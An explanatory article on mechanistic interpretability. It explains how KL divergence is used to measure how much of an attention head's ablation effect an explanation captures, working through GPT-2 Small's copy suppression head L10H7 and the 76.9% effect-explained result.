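# KL divergence as a measure of how much of a model component's effect an explanation captures

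## Ablation and the claim to have explained a component

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. They often study single components, which are parts of a model whose output can be replaced while the rest runs as usual. Researchers typically claim that a component does a particular job, such as copying names from earlier in the text. They can test this claim by deleting everything the component does except that job and measuring how much the model's predictions change. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, quantifies this change, and researchers can use it to compute what percentage of the component's effect the explanation captures. The leading example is an attention head in GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Copy Suppression*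 (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) reports that its explanation captures 76.9% of that head's effect.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the field's method as a cycle in which researchers split a network into parts, propose what each part does, and check the proposal against the model's behaviour. The percentage is used in the checking step. To interpret it, readers need to know what the parts are and what a proposal about one of them looks like.

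### How a transformer produces a prediction

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and GPT-2 Small has about 50,000 of them in its vocabulary. GPT-2 Small is a transformer, like most current language models. It first turns each token of the text into a vector called an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers. The vectors then pass through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one feed-forward block, usually called an MLP. Every head and every MLP uses the current vectors to compute a new vector for each position, which is added to the one already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so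 far.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix, W_U, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities that add up to one:

P(t) = exp(ℓₜ) / Σᵤ exp(ℓᵤ)

Every logit appears in the softmax denominator, so lowering one token's logit raises the probability of all the others. In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, with logits of 3 for "love", 2 for "war" and 0 for a third word, softmax gives "love" 71% and "war" 26%. If the logit of "love" drops by 2 and the others stay the same, "war" rises to 67%.

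Because the design is additive, the logits can be written as a sum of separate terms, one for each head, one for each MLP and one for the embedding, each multiplied by the unembedding matrix W_U (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). (A normalisation step before the unembedding rescales the total, so the terms add up exactly only if one holds that scale fixed.) Most of the work on single components relies on this decomposition. A researcher can multiply one head's output by W_U to see how much the head raises or lowers each token's logit. The result is the head's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through later components. A head can also have indirect effects, since its output is part of the input to later layers. Applying the same multiplication to the residual stream partway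 through the model, a technique called the logit lens, shows which tokens the layers up to that point already favour.

Attention heads do something MLPs cannot: they carry information from one position in the text to another. At position i, a head collects vectors from that position and all earlier ones, j, and adds a weighted sum of them to the residual stream:

hᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, and the attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive numbers that add up to one. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token's position a large weight. A second matrix, W_QK, scores each pair of positions by combining the vector at i (the query input) with the vector at j (the key input), and a softmax turns those scores into the weights.

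So a head divides into two parts. The QK circuit determines which earlier tokens the head draws on, and the OV circuit determines what it writes from them. To justify treating them separately, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every attention weight, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the second run, each head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, because the complexity of choosing among positions is all in the recorded weights. When they examined the OV circuits of a small one-layer model, they found that 10 of its 12 heads were copying, meaning that attending to a token raised that same token's logit.

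### Deleting a component

Researchers usually find out what a component contributes by removing it and observing the change, a procedure called ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, count it among the field's standard tools. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 Small. They suggested this was probably because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the component's usual output as a kind of constant offset.

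Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a reference set of texts. A head's output on a particular input can be written as that average plus a deviation from it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, describes zero ablation as removing both terms and mean ablation as removing only the deviation. Wang and colleagues give the example of a head that outputs names, whose average still carries the information that a name should come next, but not which name. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) used mean ablation to study unfinished sentences in which one of two names occurs twice, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ... John gave a drink ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models (a family of open language models) prefer the repeated name, "John", and the two researchers suspected that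 a particular set of heads was responsible. On prompts with a repeated name, they replaced each of these heads' outputs at the last token with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. In the 160-million-parameter model, this raised the correct name's logit by 0.80 relative to the repeated name's, which shows that the heads' actual outputs had favored the repeated name more than their average outputs did.

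### L10H7 and the copy suppression hypothesis

L10H7 is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. Both counts start from zero, so the head is in the second-to-last layer. It first drew attention in Wang and colleagues' study of the same sentences about Mary and John. Several heads near the end of the model, which they called name movers, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit. L10H7 and L11H10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called these two heads negative name movers and guessed that they help the model hedge, so that its loss is smaller when it is wrong.

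A head that lowers the logit of the right answer is puzzling if one looks only at sentences where the model is right. McDougall and colleagues studied L10H7 on OpenWebText, an open replication of the web text on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and proposed that the head does one general job, which they named copy suppression. In their example, the text so far is "All's fair in love and". Components in earlier layers favour "love" as the next token, because recent words are often repeated. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which raises the probability of "war". With the head ablated, the model continues with "love and love". On this account, the head lowers the logit of "Mary" for the same reason, since "Mary" occurs in the text and the name movers have already raised its logit.

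If the hypothesis is right, the head's OV circuit should lower the logit of whatever token the head attends to, and its QK circuit should direct attention to whatever token the model currently predicts. McDougall and colleagues checked both predictions against the weights, without running the model on any text.

For the OV circuit they imagined the head attending to a single token and nothing else. They represented that token by its effective embedding, which is what the model's first MLP makes of the token's embedding, because earlier studies of GPT-2 Small had found that later layers identify tokens largely from that output. They passed it through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding to get the change in every logit. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives a square table:

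W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E)

W_E is the embedding matrix and MLP₀ is the first MLP. Each column corresponds to a token the head might attend to and each row to a token whose logit might change, so the diagonal entries give each token's effect on its own logit. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative of the roughly 50,000 in its column, and for 98.86% it was in the lowest 5%.

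The test of the QK circuit uses a similar table, with W_QK in the middle. Each row stands for a token the model predicts at the current position, represented by its unembedding vector, and each column for a token the head could attend to. If L10H7 attends to the predicted token, the largest entry in each row should lie on the diagonal, and in 95.72% of rows it did. But GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the head might just match similar vectors, attending to earlier copies of the *current* token whatever the model predicts next. To test this, McDougall and colleagues rebuilt the table with effective embeddings on both sides, since such a head would compare those vectors, and the diagonal entries ranked much worse.

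Ahmad and colleagues later studied the same head with a different method. Using the sentences about names, they turned the signal from two of the name movers up and down in steps and recorded how ten later heads responded. L10H7 opposed the signal about seven times as strongly as the next head. Across the ten heads, the response tended to be stronger when a head's query weights aligned more closely with what the name movers write (a rank correlation of 0.82), while key and value weights showed no such relation. This fits the hypothesis that earlier predictions act on the head by steering its attention, but the evidence is modest because it comes from only ten heads and one kind of sentence.

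### Why the weights do not settle the head's share

This evidence makes it hard to doubt that L10H7 can suppress copies. But neither 84.70% nor 95.72% measures how much of what the head does on ordinary text is copy suppression.

Both figures give every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so a rare surname counts as much as "the". But some tokens appear in text far more often than others, and the tokens that L10H7 suppresses least include " of", " the", " in", " to" and " a", which are among the most common in English. The figures also depend only on the rank of the diagonal entries, not their size. A diagonal entry can be the most negative in its column while the other 50,000 entries together have a larger effect on the model's predictions.

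Another difficulty is that the tests feed the head idealised inputs. On real text, the residual stream at "love" holds far more than the identity of the word, since ten layers have already written to it. McDougall and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on passages where the head was most useful. They kept only the part of the key input along the token's effective embedding, and looked at the tokens the head had attended to most. Attention to those tokens had averaged 0.21, and the median change was a fall of 0.09. Something else in the vectors, which the tables leave out, therefore helps to draw the head's attention.

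Evidence from running text partly closes the gap. McDougall and colleagues collected the pairs of positions in OpenWebText where L10H7's attention exceeded 10%. In 78.24% of these pairs, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. They also sampled from the 5% of positions where ablating the head most increased the model's loss, which is minus the log of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Of these samples, 80% counted as copy suppression under explicit criteria for each step of the mechanism. But the sample includes only positions where the head helped most, which account for half of its benefit. It provides little evidence about the many positions where the head's effect was small or harmful.

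A more general test does not depend on choosing examples. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described the common practice as "ablate, then measure": researchers remove the parts that an interpretation marks as unimportant and check that the model performs as before. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* makes this systematic by replacing every activation that should not matter under the hypothesis with the activation from some other input. Wang and colleagues had used the idea for a whole circuit, meaning a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and tested whether the circuit could still complete the sentences about Mary and John.

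The same test works inside a single head if the hypothesis specifies exactly which part of the head's output it covers. McDougall and colleagues built such a test for L10H7, called copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA). In "All's fair in love and", the head's output at "and" is a sum of contributions from each earlier token. The model favours "love" at that point, so CSPA keeps the contribution from "love", but only the part that lowers the logit of "love". It replaces the contributions from the other words with averages. The altered model then runs on a large sample of ordinary text, including positions where nobody would have thought to look for copy suppression.

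If the hypothesis covers everything the head does, the altered model's predictions should match the original's. If it covers little, the predictions should change about as much as they do when the whole head is ablated. The comparison with full ablation is necessary because, if the head has hardly any effect, the altered model's predictions will nearly match the original's under any hypothesis.

At every position, the researcher then has two lists of some 50,000 next-token probabilities to compare: the clean distribution, written π, from the unaltered model, and the ablated distribution, from the model after the replacement. Checking only whether the top token is the same would be too coarse, since the other probabilities can shift a good deal without changing which token is on top.

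## What KL divergence measures between two sets of predictions

KL divergence reduces the two lists of probabilities to a single number. For every token in the vocabulary, the researcher divides the clean probability by the ablated probability and takes the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, in which each token counts in proportion to its clean probability:

D_KL(π‖π′) = Σₜ π(t) log( π(t) / π′(t) )

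Here π′ is any ablated distribution. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and dividing it by log 2 (about 0.693) converts it to bits.

An invented example with three tokens shows the calculation. Suppose after "All's fair in love and" the unaltered model gives "war" a probability of 0.5, "love" 0.3, and a third token, standing for the rest of the vocabulary, 0.2. Suppose also that one head's only effect is to lower the logit of "love" by one. Deleting the head raises that logit by one, so after softmax the probability of "love" is higher and the probabilities of the other two tokens are lower.

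| Token | Clean | Ablated | Log of clean/ablated | Contribution to KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | 0.500 | 0.330 | 0.416 | 0.208 |
| love | 0.300 | 0.538 | −0.584 | −0.175 |
| other | 0.200 | 0.132 | 0.416 | 0.083 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.116 |

Each log ratio in the table is the ablated model's extra loss if that token comes next. The total of 0.116 nats is the KL divergence, which is the average extra loss when the next token is sampled from the clean model's predictions. The change in loss measured on real text can differ from the KL divergence because a human writer chose the next token.

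A single token can contribute a negative amount, as "love" does here, but the total is never negative. This follows because log x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Substituting π′(t)/π(t) for x and averaging under π gives −D_KL ≤ Σₜ (π′(t) − π(t)), and the sum is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. Equality requires π′(t) = π(t) for every token, so the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical. McDougall and colleagues gave this as a reason for choosing the measure, since zero then means that the ablation has preserved all of the head's effect on the predictions.

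KL divergence has no upper limit. If an ablation cut the probability of "war" from 0.5 to 0.001 and shared the lost probability between the other two tokens in proportion to their original probabilities, the divergence would be 2.76 nats, and every further tenfold cut would add about 1.15. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a language model's divergence stays finite, but it can be very large at a single position.

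KL divergence also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Raising the logit of "love" by one gives a divergence of 0.116 nats, and raising it by one again gives another 0.117, measured from the new distribution. The divergence from the original distribution to the final one is 0.470, about twice the sum of the two steps. A researcher therefore cannot add the divergences from successive ablations to get their combined divergence.

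### The order of the two distributions

Swapping the two distributions generally changes the result. In the example above, D_KL(π′‖π) is 0.122 nats rather than 0.116. McDougall and colleagues put the clean distribution first. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) use the same order in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduced a widely used method for finding circuits. Zhang and Nanda (2023) also use it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, which compares metrics and ablation methods.

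KL divergence weights each token by its probability in the distribution that comes first. With the clean distribution first, the divergence is largest when an ablation takes probability away from tokens that are likely under the unaltered model. In the reverse order, it is largest when an ablation gives substantial probability to tokens that are very unlikely under the unaltered model. Cutting the probability of "war" from 0.5 to 0.001 gives a divergence of 2.76 nats with the clean distribution first and only 0.69 in the reverse order. If an ablation instead raises a token from 0.001 to 0.5 and the other tokens keep their proportions, the two values are swapped.

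McDougall and colleagues also mention that the usual order, D_KL(π‖π′), is convenient because it is linear in the ablated log probabilities. The clean distribution π does not depend on the ablation, so the divergence equals a constant minus the average of the ablated log probabilities, weighted by the clean probabilities.

Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation distance are symmetric, so neither requires choosing an order for the two distributions. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of each distribution's KL divergence from the average of the two. It never exceeds log 2, or 0.693 nats, and is 0.029 in the three-token example. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is also the largest difference in the probability that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. It lies between 0 and 1 and obeys the triangle inequality. Deleting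 the head in the example moves 0.238 of the probability onto "love", so the total variation distance is 0.238.

Total variation depends on differences between probabilities rather than their ratios, so it barely changes when a token's probability is already close to zero and falls further. Cutting "war" from 0.5 to 0.001 gives a total variation of 0.499, and cutting it to one in a million gives 0.500, while the KL divergence rises from 2.76 to 6.21 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence guarantees that no set of tokens has gained or lost much probability. In the running example, this bound is 0.241, just above the actual total variation.

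### From a change in logits to a divergence

Components act on logits, so it helps to express KL divergence in terms of how much an ablation changes them. Let δₜ be the ablated logit of token t minus its clean logit. Softmax turns the new logits into

π′(t) = π(t) exp(δₜ) / E_π[exp δ]

where E_π denotes an average over the vocabulary in which each token counts in proportion to its clean probability. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Dividing π(t) by π′(t) and taking logarithms leaves log E_π[exp δ] − δₜ, and averaging that under π gives

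D_KL(π‖π′) = log E_π[exp δ] − E_π[δ]

This formula is exact for any ablation because δ is the total change in the final logits, including both direct and indirect effects. In the example, δ is 1 for "love" and 0 for the other tokens. The average of exp δ is 0.7 + 0.3 × 2.718 = 1.515, and its logarithm is 0.416. Subtracting the average of δ, which is 0.3, gives 0.116 again.

Adding the same constant to every δₜ raises both terms by that constant, so the divergence stays the same. It should, because adding a constant to all logits leaves every probability unchanged. In contrast, a component that added five to every logit would produce large raw logit changes without affecting the predictions.

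When the changes are small, expanding the logarithm gives a simpler form:

D_KL(π‖π′) ≈ ½ Var_π(δ)

The variance is the average squared distance between each token's δ and the average δ, with both averages weighted by the clean probabilities. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Half of this gives an approximate divergence of 0.105 nats, compared with the exact 0.116. Most of the gap comes from the next term in the expansion, one sixth of the third central moment, which adds 0.014 here.

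The variance form implies that KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. The table below shows the KL divergence when the logit of "love" is raised by different amounts.

| Rise in the logit of "love" | Exact KL (nats) | Half the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00106 | 0.00105 |
| 0.2 | 0.00431 | 0.00420 |
| 1 | 0.116 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.470 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.63 |
| 10 | 5.80 | 10.5 |

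Doubling a small logit change roughly quadruples the divergence. For large changes, the growth slows to nearly linear, because "love" already has almost all the probability and raising its logit by one more mainly lowers the other tokens' log probabilities by one. The quadratic growth affects how to read percentages built from KL divergences. When the changes are small, an ablation that gets every logit change half right leaves about a quarter of the divergence.

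For small ablations, reversing the order of the distributions in KL divergence also gives about half the variance, and Jensen–Shannon divergence gives about one eighth of it, so all three rank such ablations the same way. Total variation, by contrast, grows in proportion to the change rather than to its square.

A component's measured effect also depends on the prediction it acts on. If an ablation changes only one token's logit, by δ, and that token has clean probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)δ². Raising the logit by one gives a KL divergence of 0.007 nats when p is 0.01, 0.116 when p is 0.3 and 0.018 when p is 0.95. The same write to the residual stream therefore produces the largest divergence when the model is undecided about the token.

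This weighting addresses a weakness of the tests on the weights of L10H7, which gave a rare surname as much influence as "the". KL divergence weights each token by the probability the model assigns it at that point in the text. The drawback is that changes to very unlikely tokens barely affect the measure. McDougall and colleagues point out that if the correct token has a tiny probability, a head can change that token's logit, and therefore the loss, with almost no effect on KL divergence.

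### KL divergence or a task score

The main alternative to KL divergence in circuit studies is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For the sentences about Mary and John, it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Researchers compare this score before and after an ablation.

A logit difference requires someone to choose the two answers in advance. That is easy when every prompt follows the same template, but much harder on ordinary web text, where the next token may have dozens of reasonable alternatives and no single one is clearly the wrong answer to compare against. KL divergence needs no labels, as Conmy and colleagues point out, and can be computed for any next-token prediction. It also covers the whole vocabulary, so it detects damage to predictions that a comparison of two answers would miss.

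A circuit can keep most of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" while changing the rest of the distribution considerably. Conmy and colleagues tested the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand for the Mary and John sentences. Its logit difference was 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model, so by that score it retained 79% of the behaviour. But the KL divergence between its predictions and the model's was 0.44 nats, nearly four times the divergence in the three-token example.

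Conmy and colleagues compared the two kinds of score using ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), an algorithm that prunes a model down to a circuit. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose edges connect earlier components to later ones. Working backwards from the output, it tests each edge by replacing its signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt, which doesn't produce the behaviour under study. If this raises the KL divergence from the full model by less than a set threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently. The researchers can replace KL divergence with another score and check whether ACDC still finds the circuits that people had found by hand.

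The comparison covered three language tasks: the sentences about names, sentences in which a war's end year must be later than its start year (Greater-Than), and Python documentation in which the model must supply the next variable name (Docstring). It also included Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. The table gives the area under a curve that plots correctly recovered edges against false ones. An area of 1 means perfect recovery, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

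| Task | ACDC, KL | ACDC, task score | Subnetwork Probing, KL | Subnetwork Probing, task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.806 | 0.812 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.937 | 0.942 |

KL divergence helped ACDC considerably on two tasks. It clearly helped Subnetwork Probing only on the sentences about names, so part of its advantage depends on the search algorithm. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that these circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss important ones.

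Appendix C of the paper calls KL divergence "the least flawed of all metrics we tried" and recommends that more researchers use it. It also says that results vary too much between tasks for a general verdict, and names Docstring as the exception to KL divergence's effectiveness. The evidence for that exception is mixed. The paper's text says that ACDC recovered the Docstring circuit better with the task score, but its table of areas gives KL divergence a slightly larger area, 0.982 against 0.972.

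The individual Docstring circuits show a clearer difference, but it is hard to interpret. One ACDC run with KL divergence kept 34 edges, and the resulting circuit had a logit difference of −1.7, meaning it preferred wrong variable names. The full model's logit difference was 0.48. A run that used the logit difference kept 98 edges and reached 0.32. Its circuit also had a lower KL divergence, 0.67 nats against 1.2, but was nearly three times as large. With a lower threshold, a KL divergence run kept 258 edges and reached a logit difference of 0.58 and a divergence of 0.33 nats. Circuit size therefore accounts for at least some of the gap.

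Appendix C also describes how maximising the logit difference can produce circuits that score higher than the model they came from. When Conmy and colleagues did this on the sentences about names, some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model. Such circuits perform the task more strongly than the model does, so they do not describe the model accurately. Using the model's score as a target instead made the algorithm unstable, because whether removing an edge helped depended on whether the current circuit was above or below that target. Overshooting and undershooting both increase KL divergence.

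### Heads that work against the answer

This property matters especially for L10H7, which lowers the correct answer's logit on the sentences about names, so deleting it raises the logit difference. An algorithm that removes whatever does not help the logit difference will therefore remove L10H7. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC did not recover the negative name movers at any threshold when it maximised the logit difference. With KL divergence it did recover them, but only at a very low threshold, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained many heads with no known role in the task.

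The logit difference can detect such heads. Zhang and Nanda ran the model on corrupted prompts, restored one head's original output at a time, and recorded every head whose effect was more than two standard deviations above or below the mean. L10H7 and L11H10 met this threshold under both the logit difference and KL divergence. ACDC missed such heads because it kept only the edges that improved the score.

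The probability of the correct name was a worse metric. It failed to detect L11H10 in the version where the corrupted prompt swapped one name for the other, because the correct name's average probability on those prompts was already 0.03 and the head could barely lower it further.

Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference for locating the components behind a task. They imagine a head that raises the logits of all names equally. This head helps the model predict that a name comes next but has no part in choosing between "Mary" and "John", so the logit difference correctly leaves it out, while KL divergence counts its effect. If the clean model gave the two names a combined probability of 0.6, deleting a head that raised both logits by 1 would produce a KL divergence of 0.123 nats and no change in the logit difference.

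Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, reach a similar conclusion from practical experience. They advise researchers to compute several metrics, and they trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree. They argue mainly that components add vectors to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit difference, whatever the other components are doing. The effect of the same vector on probabilities depends on how likely the tokens already were. KL divergence also depends on this, which is why the same logit change gave values of 0.007, 0.116 and 0.018 nats.

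They regard KL divergence as a good metric for comparing the model's full output. They also note that it penalises deviations in both directions, which helps with negative heads, but that it also tracks variation a researcher may not care about. With the logit difference, an intervention that simply damages the model can look like an improvement, because the model often gives a wrong answer a high probability on a corrupted prompt, and the damage can lower that answer's logit.

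The disagreement largely reflects different research questions. A researcher looking for the heads that choose between two names can reasonably exclude everything that affects both names equally. Under the broader copy suppression hypothesis, one mechanism accounts for most of what L10H7 does across ordinary text. If the head also shifted probability among unrelated words, that would count against the hypothesis, but a score restricted to two chosen tokens could miss it. A test of this hypothesis should therefore include the extra variation that KL divergence picks up.

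### Why the gradient vanishes at the clean model

KL divergence has a technical drawback in searches over many components. GPT-2 Small has more than 32,000 edges, and testing each one by ablation requires a separate run of the model. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate from gradients, which give the rate at which a score changes as an internal activation changes. If an edge carries e on the clean prompt and e* on the corrupted one, the estimated effect of replacing it is

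(e* − e) · ∂L/∂e

where L is the score and the gradient comes from the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge.

With KL divergence as the score, every gradient-based estimate is zero. The clean model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so the gradient at the clean run is also zero. The logit formula gives the same result, because the derivative of D_KL(π‖π′) with respect to δₜ is π′(t) − π(t), which is zero for every token before anything has changed. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) identified this limitation in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and used task scores such as the logit difference instead.

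*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) keeps KL divergence by blending the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts in several proportions, running the model on each blend, and averaging the gradients. The gradient is zero at the clean prompt but generally not at the other blends, because their predictions differ from the clean ones. Hanna et al. found that five blends were enough in practice.

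The three-token example shows why averaging the gradient works. At the clean distribution, the gradient with respect to the logit of "love" is zero. Halfway through that logit's increase of 1, the probability of "love" is 0.414, so the gradient is 0.414 − 0.3 = 0.114. Averaging the gradient over the whole increase gives exactly the KL divergence, 0.116.

The problem affects estimates based on the slope at the clean run, but it does not affect the test of L10H7, because McDougall and colleagues ran the altered model and computed the divergence from its actual predictions.

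### What recent circuit studies use

Work on circuits for particular tasks has mostly settled on the logit difference. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of locating circuits, adopted it on the recommendation of Zhang and Nanda. The benchmark measures faithfulness by comparing a circuit's logit difference with the full model's, and faithfulness equals 1 when the two match. Its two summary scores are both computed from the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The area under the curve is higher when circuits include components that improve performance, while the area between the curve and 1 measures how closely the circuits reproduce the model's preference for the correct answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition for such methods that used the same scores.

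*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) also uses the benchmark's scores but objects to the second one because it penalizes methods that correctly identify strong negative components. Such a method will include these components in its circuits, which lowers faithfulness, so finding a head such as L10H7 could lower the method's score.

Researchers still use KL divergence alongside the logit difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes both as ways to measure a circuit's faithfulness. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a task by a set of inputs and any single score computed from the logits, such as the logit difference.

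*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reports both KL divergence and faithfulness for the sentences about names. It builds circuits from learned features, which are smaller units than attention heads, and compares several methods for choosing which features to keep. With 50 features per prompt in Llama-3.2-1B, two of the methods had almost the same average KL divergence, 1.32 and 1.33 nats, but faithfulness scores of 0.15 and 0.27. In Gemma-2-2B, the two measures ranked the same methods in opposite orders, since the method with higher faithfulness (0.29 against 0.26) also had higher divergence (0.91 nats against 0.86). These gaps are small compared with the reported standard deviations, so they do not establish which method is better, but they do show that the two measures can rank methods differently even on a single task.

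## The effect-explained ratio and the 76.9% result

McDougall and colleagues designed copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA) to test their account of head L10H7. CSPA limits what the head can write (the OV edit) and which earlier tokens it can draw on (the QK edit). The effect-explained ratio compares the KL divergence that CSPA causes with the divergence that mean ablation causes.

### What CSPA keeps

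The tokens that the head can attend to from a given position are its source tokens. Let r_S be the vector that source token S contributes to the head's output, already multiplied by its attention weight, and let u_S be the unembedding vector of S. Apart from the scale that the final normalisation sets, the dot product r_S · u_S is the amount by which this vector changes the logit of S. From each vector, the OV edit keeps only

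min(0, r_S · u_S) · u_S / |u_S|²

If the head lowers the logit of S, the formula gives the projection of r_S onto u_S, which lowers that logit by exactly as much as r_S does. If the head raises the logit, the formula gives zero, which removes any copying. CSPA mean-ablates everything else.

Suppose vectors had two coordinates instead of 768. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "love", (0.2, 1) for "war" and (0, 0) for the third token in the running example. At "and", the head attends to the earlier "love" and writes (−1, 0.5), and its average output is zero. This vector lowers the logit of "love" by 1 and raises the logit of "war" by 0.3. The OV edit reduces it to (−1, 0), which still lowers "love" by 1 but now lowers "war" by 0.2, because the vectors for "love" and "war" partly point the same way. The edit therefore deletes the head's effect on every other token, except the part due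 to that token's similarity to the source token.

That exception matters because L10H7 often suppresses a variant of the word it attends to. In 42% of the strongly attended pairs that McDougall and colleagues collected from OpenWebText, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a variant of the source token, such as a plural, another form of the verb, or a capitalized version. In a passage about America's private prisons, for instance, the head attends to " prisons" and suppresses " prison" most.

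The average cosine similarity between the source token and its most suppressed variant was 0.52. If their unembedding vectors are equally long, the piece that CSPA keeps lowers the variant's logit by about half as much as the source token's. The original head lowered the variant's logit by more than the source token's, so CSPA typically removes about half or more of the variant's suppression. McDougall and colleagues suspect that "semantic copy suppression", in which the head suppresses all close variants of a word, would describe the head's behavior better than the narrower account that CSPA tests.

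The QK edit limits which source tokens can contribute. At each position, it uses the logit lens to measure how strongly the model predicts each source token as the next token. It leaves the head's contributions from the top 5% of source tokens unchanged and mean-ablates the rest. In a 400-token passage, the top 5% would be 20 tokens. ("All's fair in love and" only illustrates the rule, since 5% of its tokens is less than one token.) Because the cut-off is relative, CSPA keeps 5% of the source tokens even at positions where the model predicts none of them strongly.

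The QK edit also keeps the original model's attention weights on the surviving tokens, so CSPA doesn't have to predict how strongly the head will attend to "love". It tests whether the head's attention to other, less strongly predicted tokens matters. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it is in a given context.

### From two divergences to a percentage

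At every position in a sample of OpenWebText, there are now three distributions for the next token: the clean distribution π, the distribution π_CSPA after both edits, and the distribution π_MA after mean ablation of the head's direct effect. McDougall and colleagues averaged D_KL(π‖π_CSPA) over the sample to get D_CSPA, and averaged D_KL(π‖π_MA) to get D_MA. They defined

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

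In the two-coordinate example, mean ablation removes the head's effects on both "love" and "war", which causes a divergence of 0.176 nats. The OV edit causes a divergence of 0.031 nats, so the score for this single position is 1 − 0.031/0.176, or 82%. The edited head suppresses "love" as much as before, so the missing 18% comes entirely from its changed effect on "war".

KL divergence is convenient because a value of zero means identical predictions. It also suits the aim of the test, which was to find out whether the mechanism McDougall and colleagues proposed reproduces what the head does. KL divergence measures how much the head changes the predictions, whether the change helps or harms, while the change in loss measures how useful the head is to the model. An account of L10H7 should include the cases where it wrongly suppresses a word that does come next.

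*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) proposes a close predecessor of this ratio as part of a general way to test claims that only certain paths through a network matter. The method feeds the supposedly unimportant paths with signals from a different input and measures how far the output moves. The average movement, called the "average unexplained effect", is divided by the movement when every path gets the other input, and the result is subtracted from one. The researcher chooses how to measure movement, and KL divergence is one option the paper lists. L10H7's score has the same form, with the effect of mean-ablating that head as the denominator.

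A score of 100% means that D_CSPA is zero. KL divergence is never negative, so divergences at different positions cannot cancel out, and the altered model's predictions must match the original's at every position in the sample. A score of 0% means that the altered model diverges from the original as much, on average, as the mean-ablated model does. The two models' predictions can still differ from each other, because they can diverge from the original's in different ways.

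Scores can also fall below 0%, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, when the proposed explanation moves the output further than the baseline does. The table shows this for the simpler version of the three-token example, in which the head's only effect is to lower the logit of "love" by one. It gives the scores of several explanations that predict different amounts of suppression.

| Change that the explanation keeps | Error in the logit of "love" | KL (nats) | Score |
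|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers "love" by 2 | −1 | 0.090 | 22% |
| Lowers "love" by 1 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Lowers "love" by 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 94% |
| Lowers "love" by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.028 | 76% |
| Lowers "love" by 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.064 | 45% |
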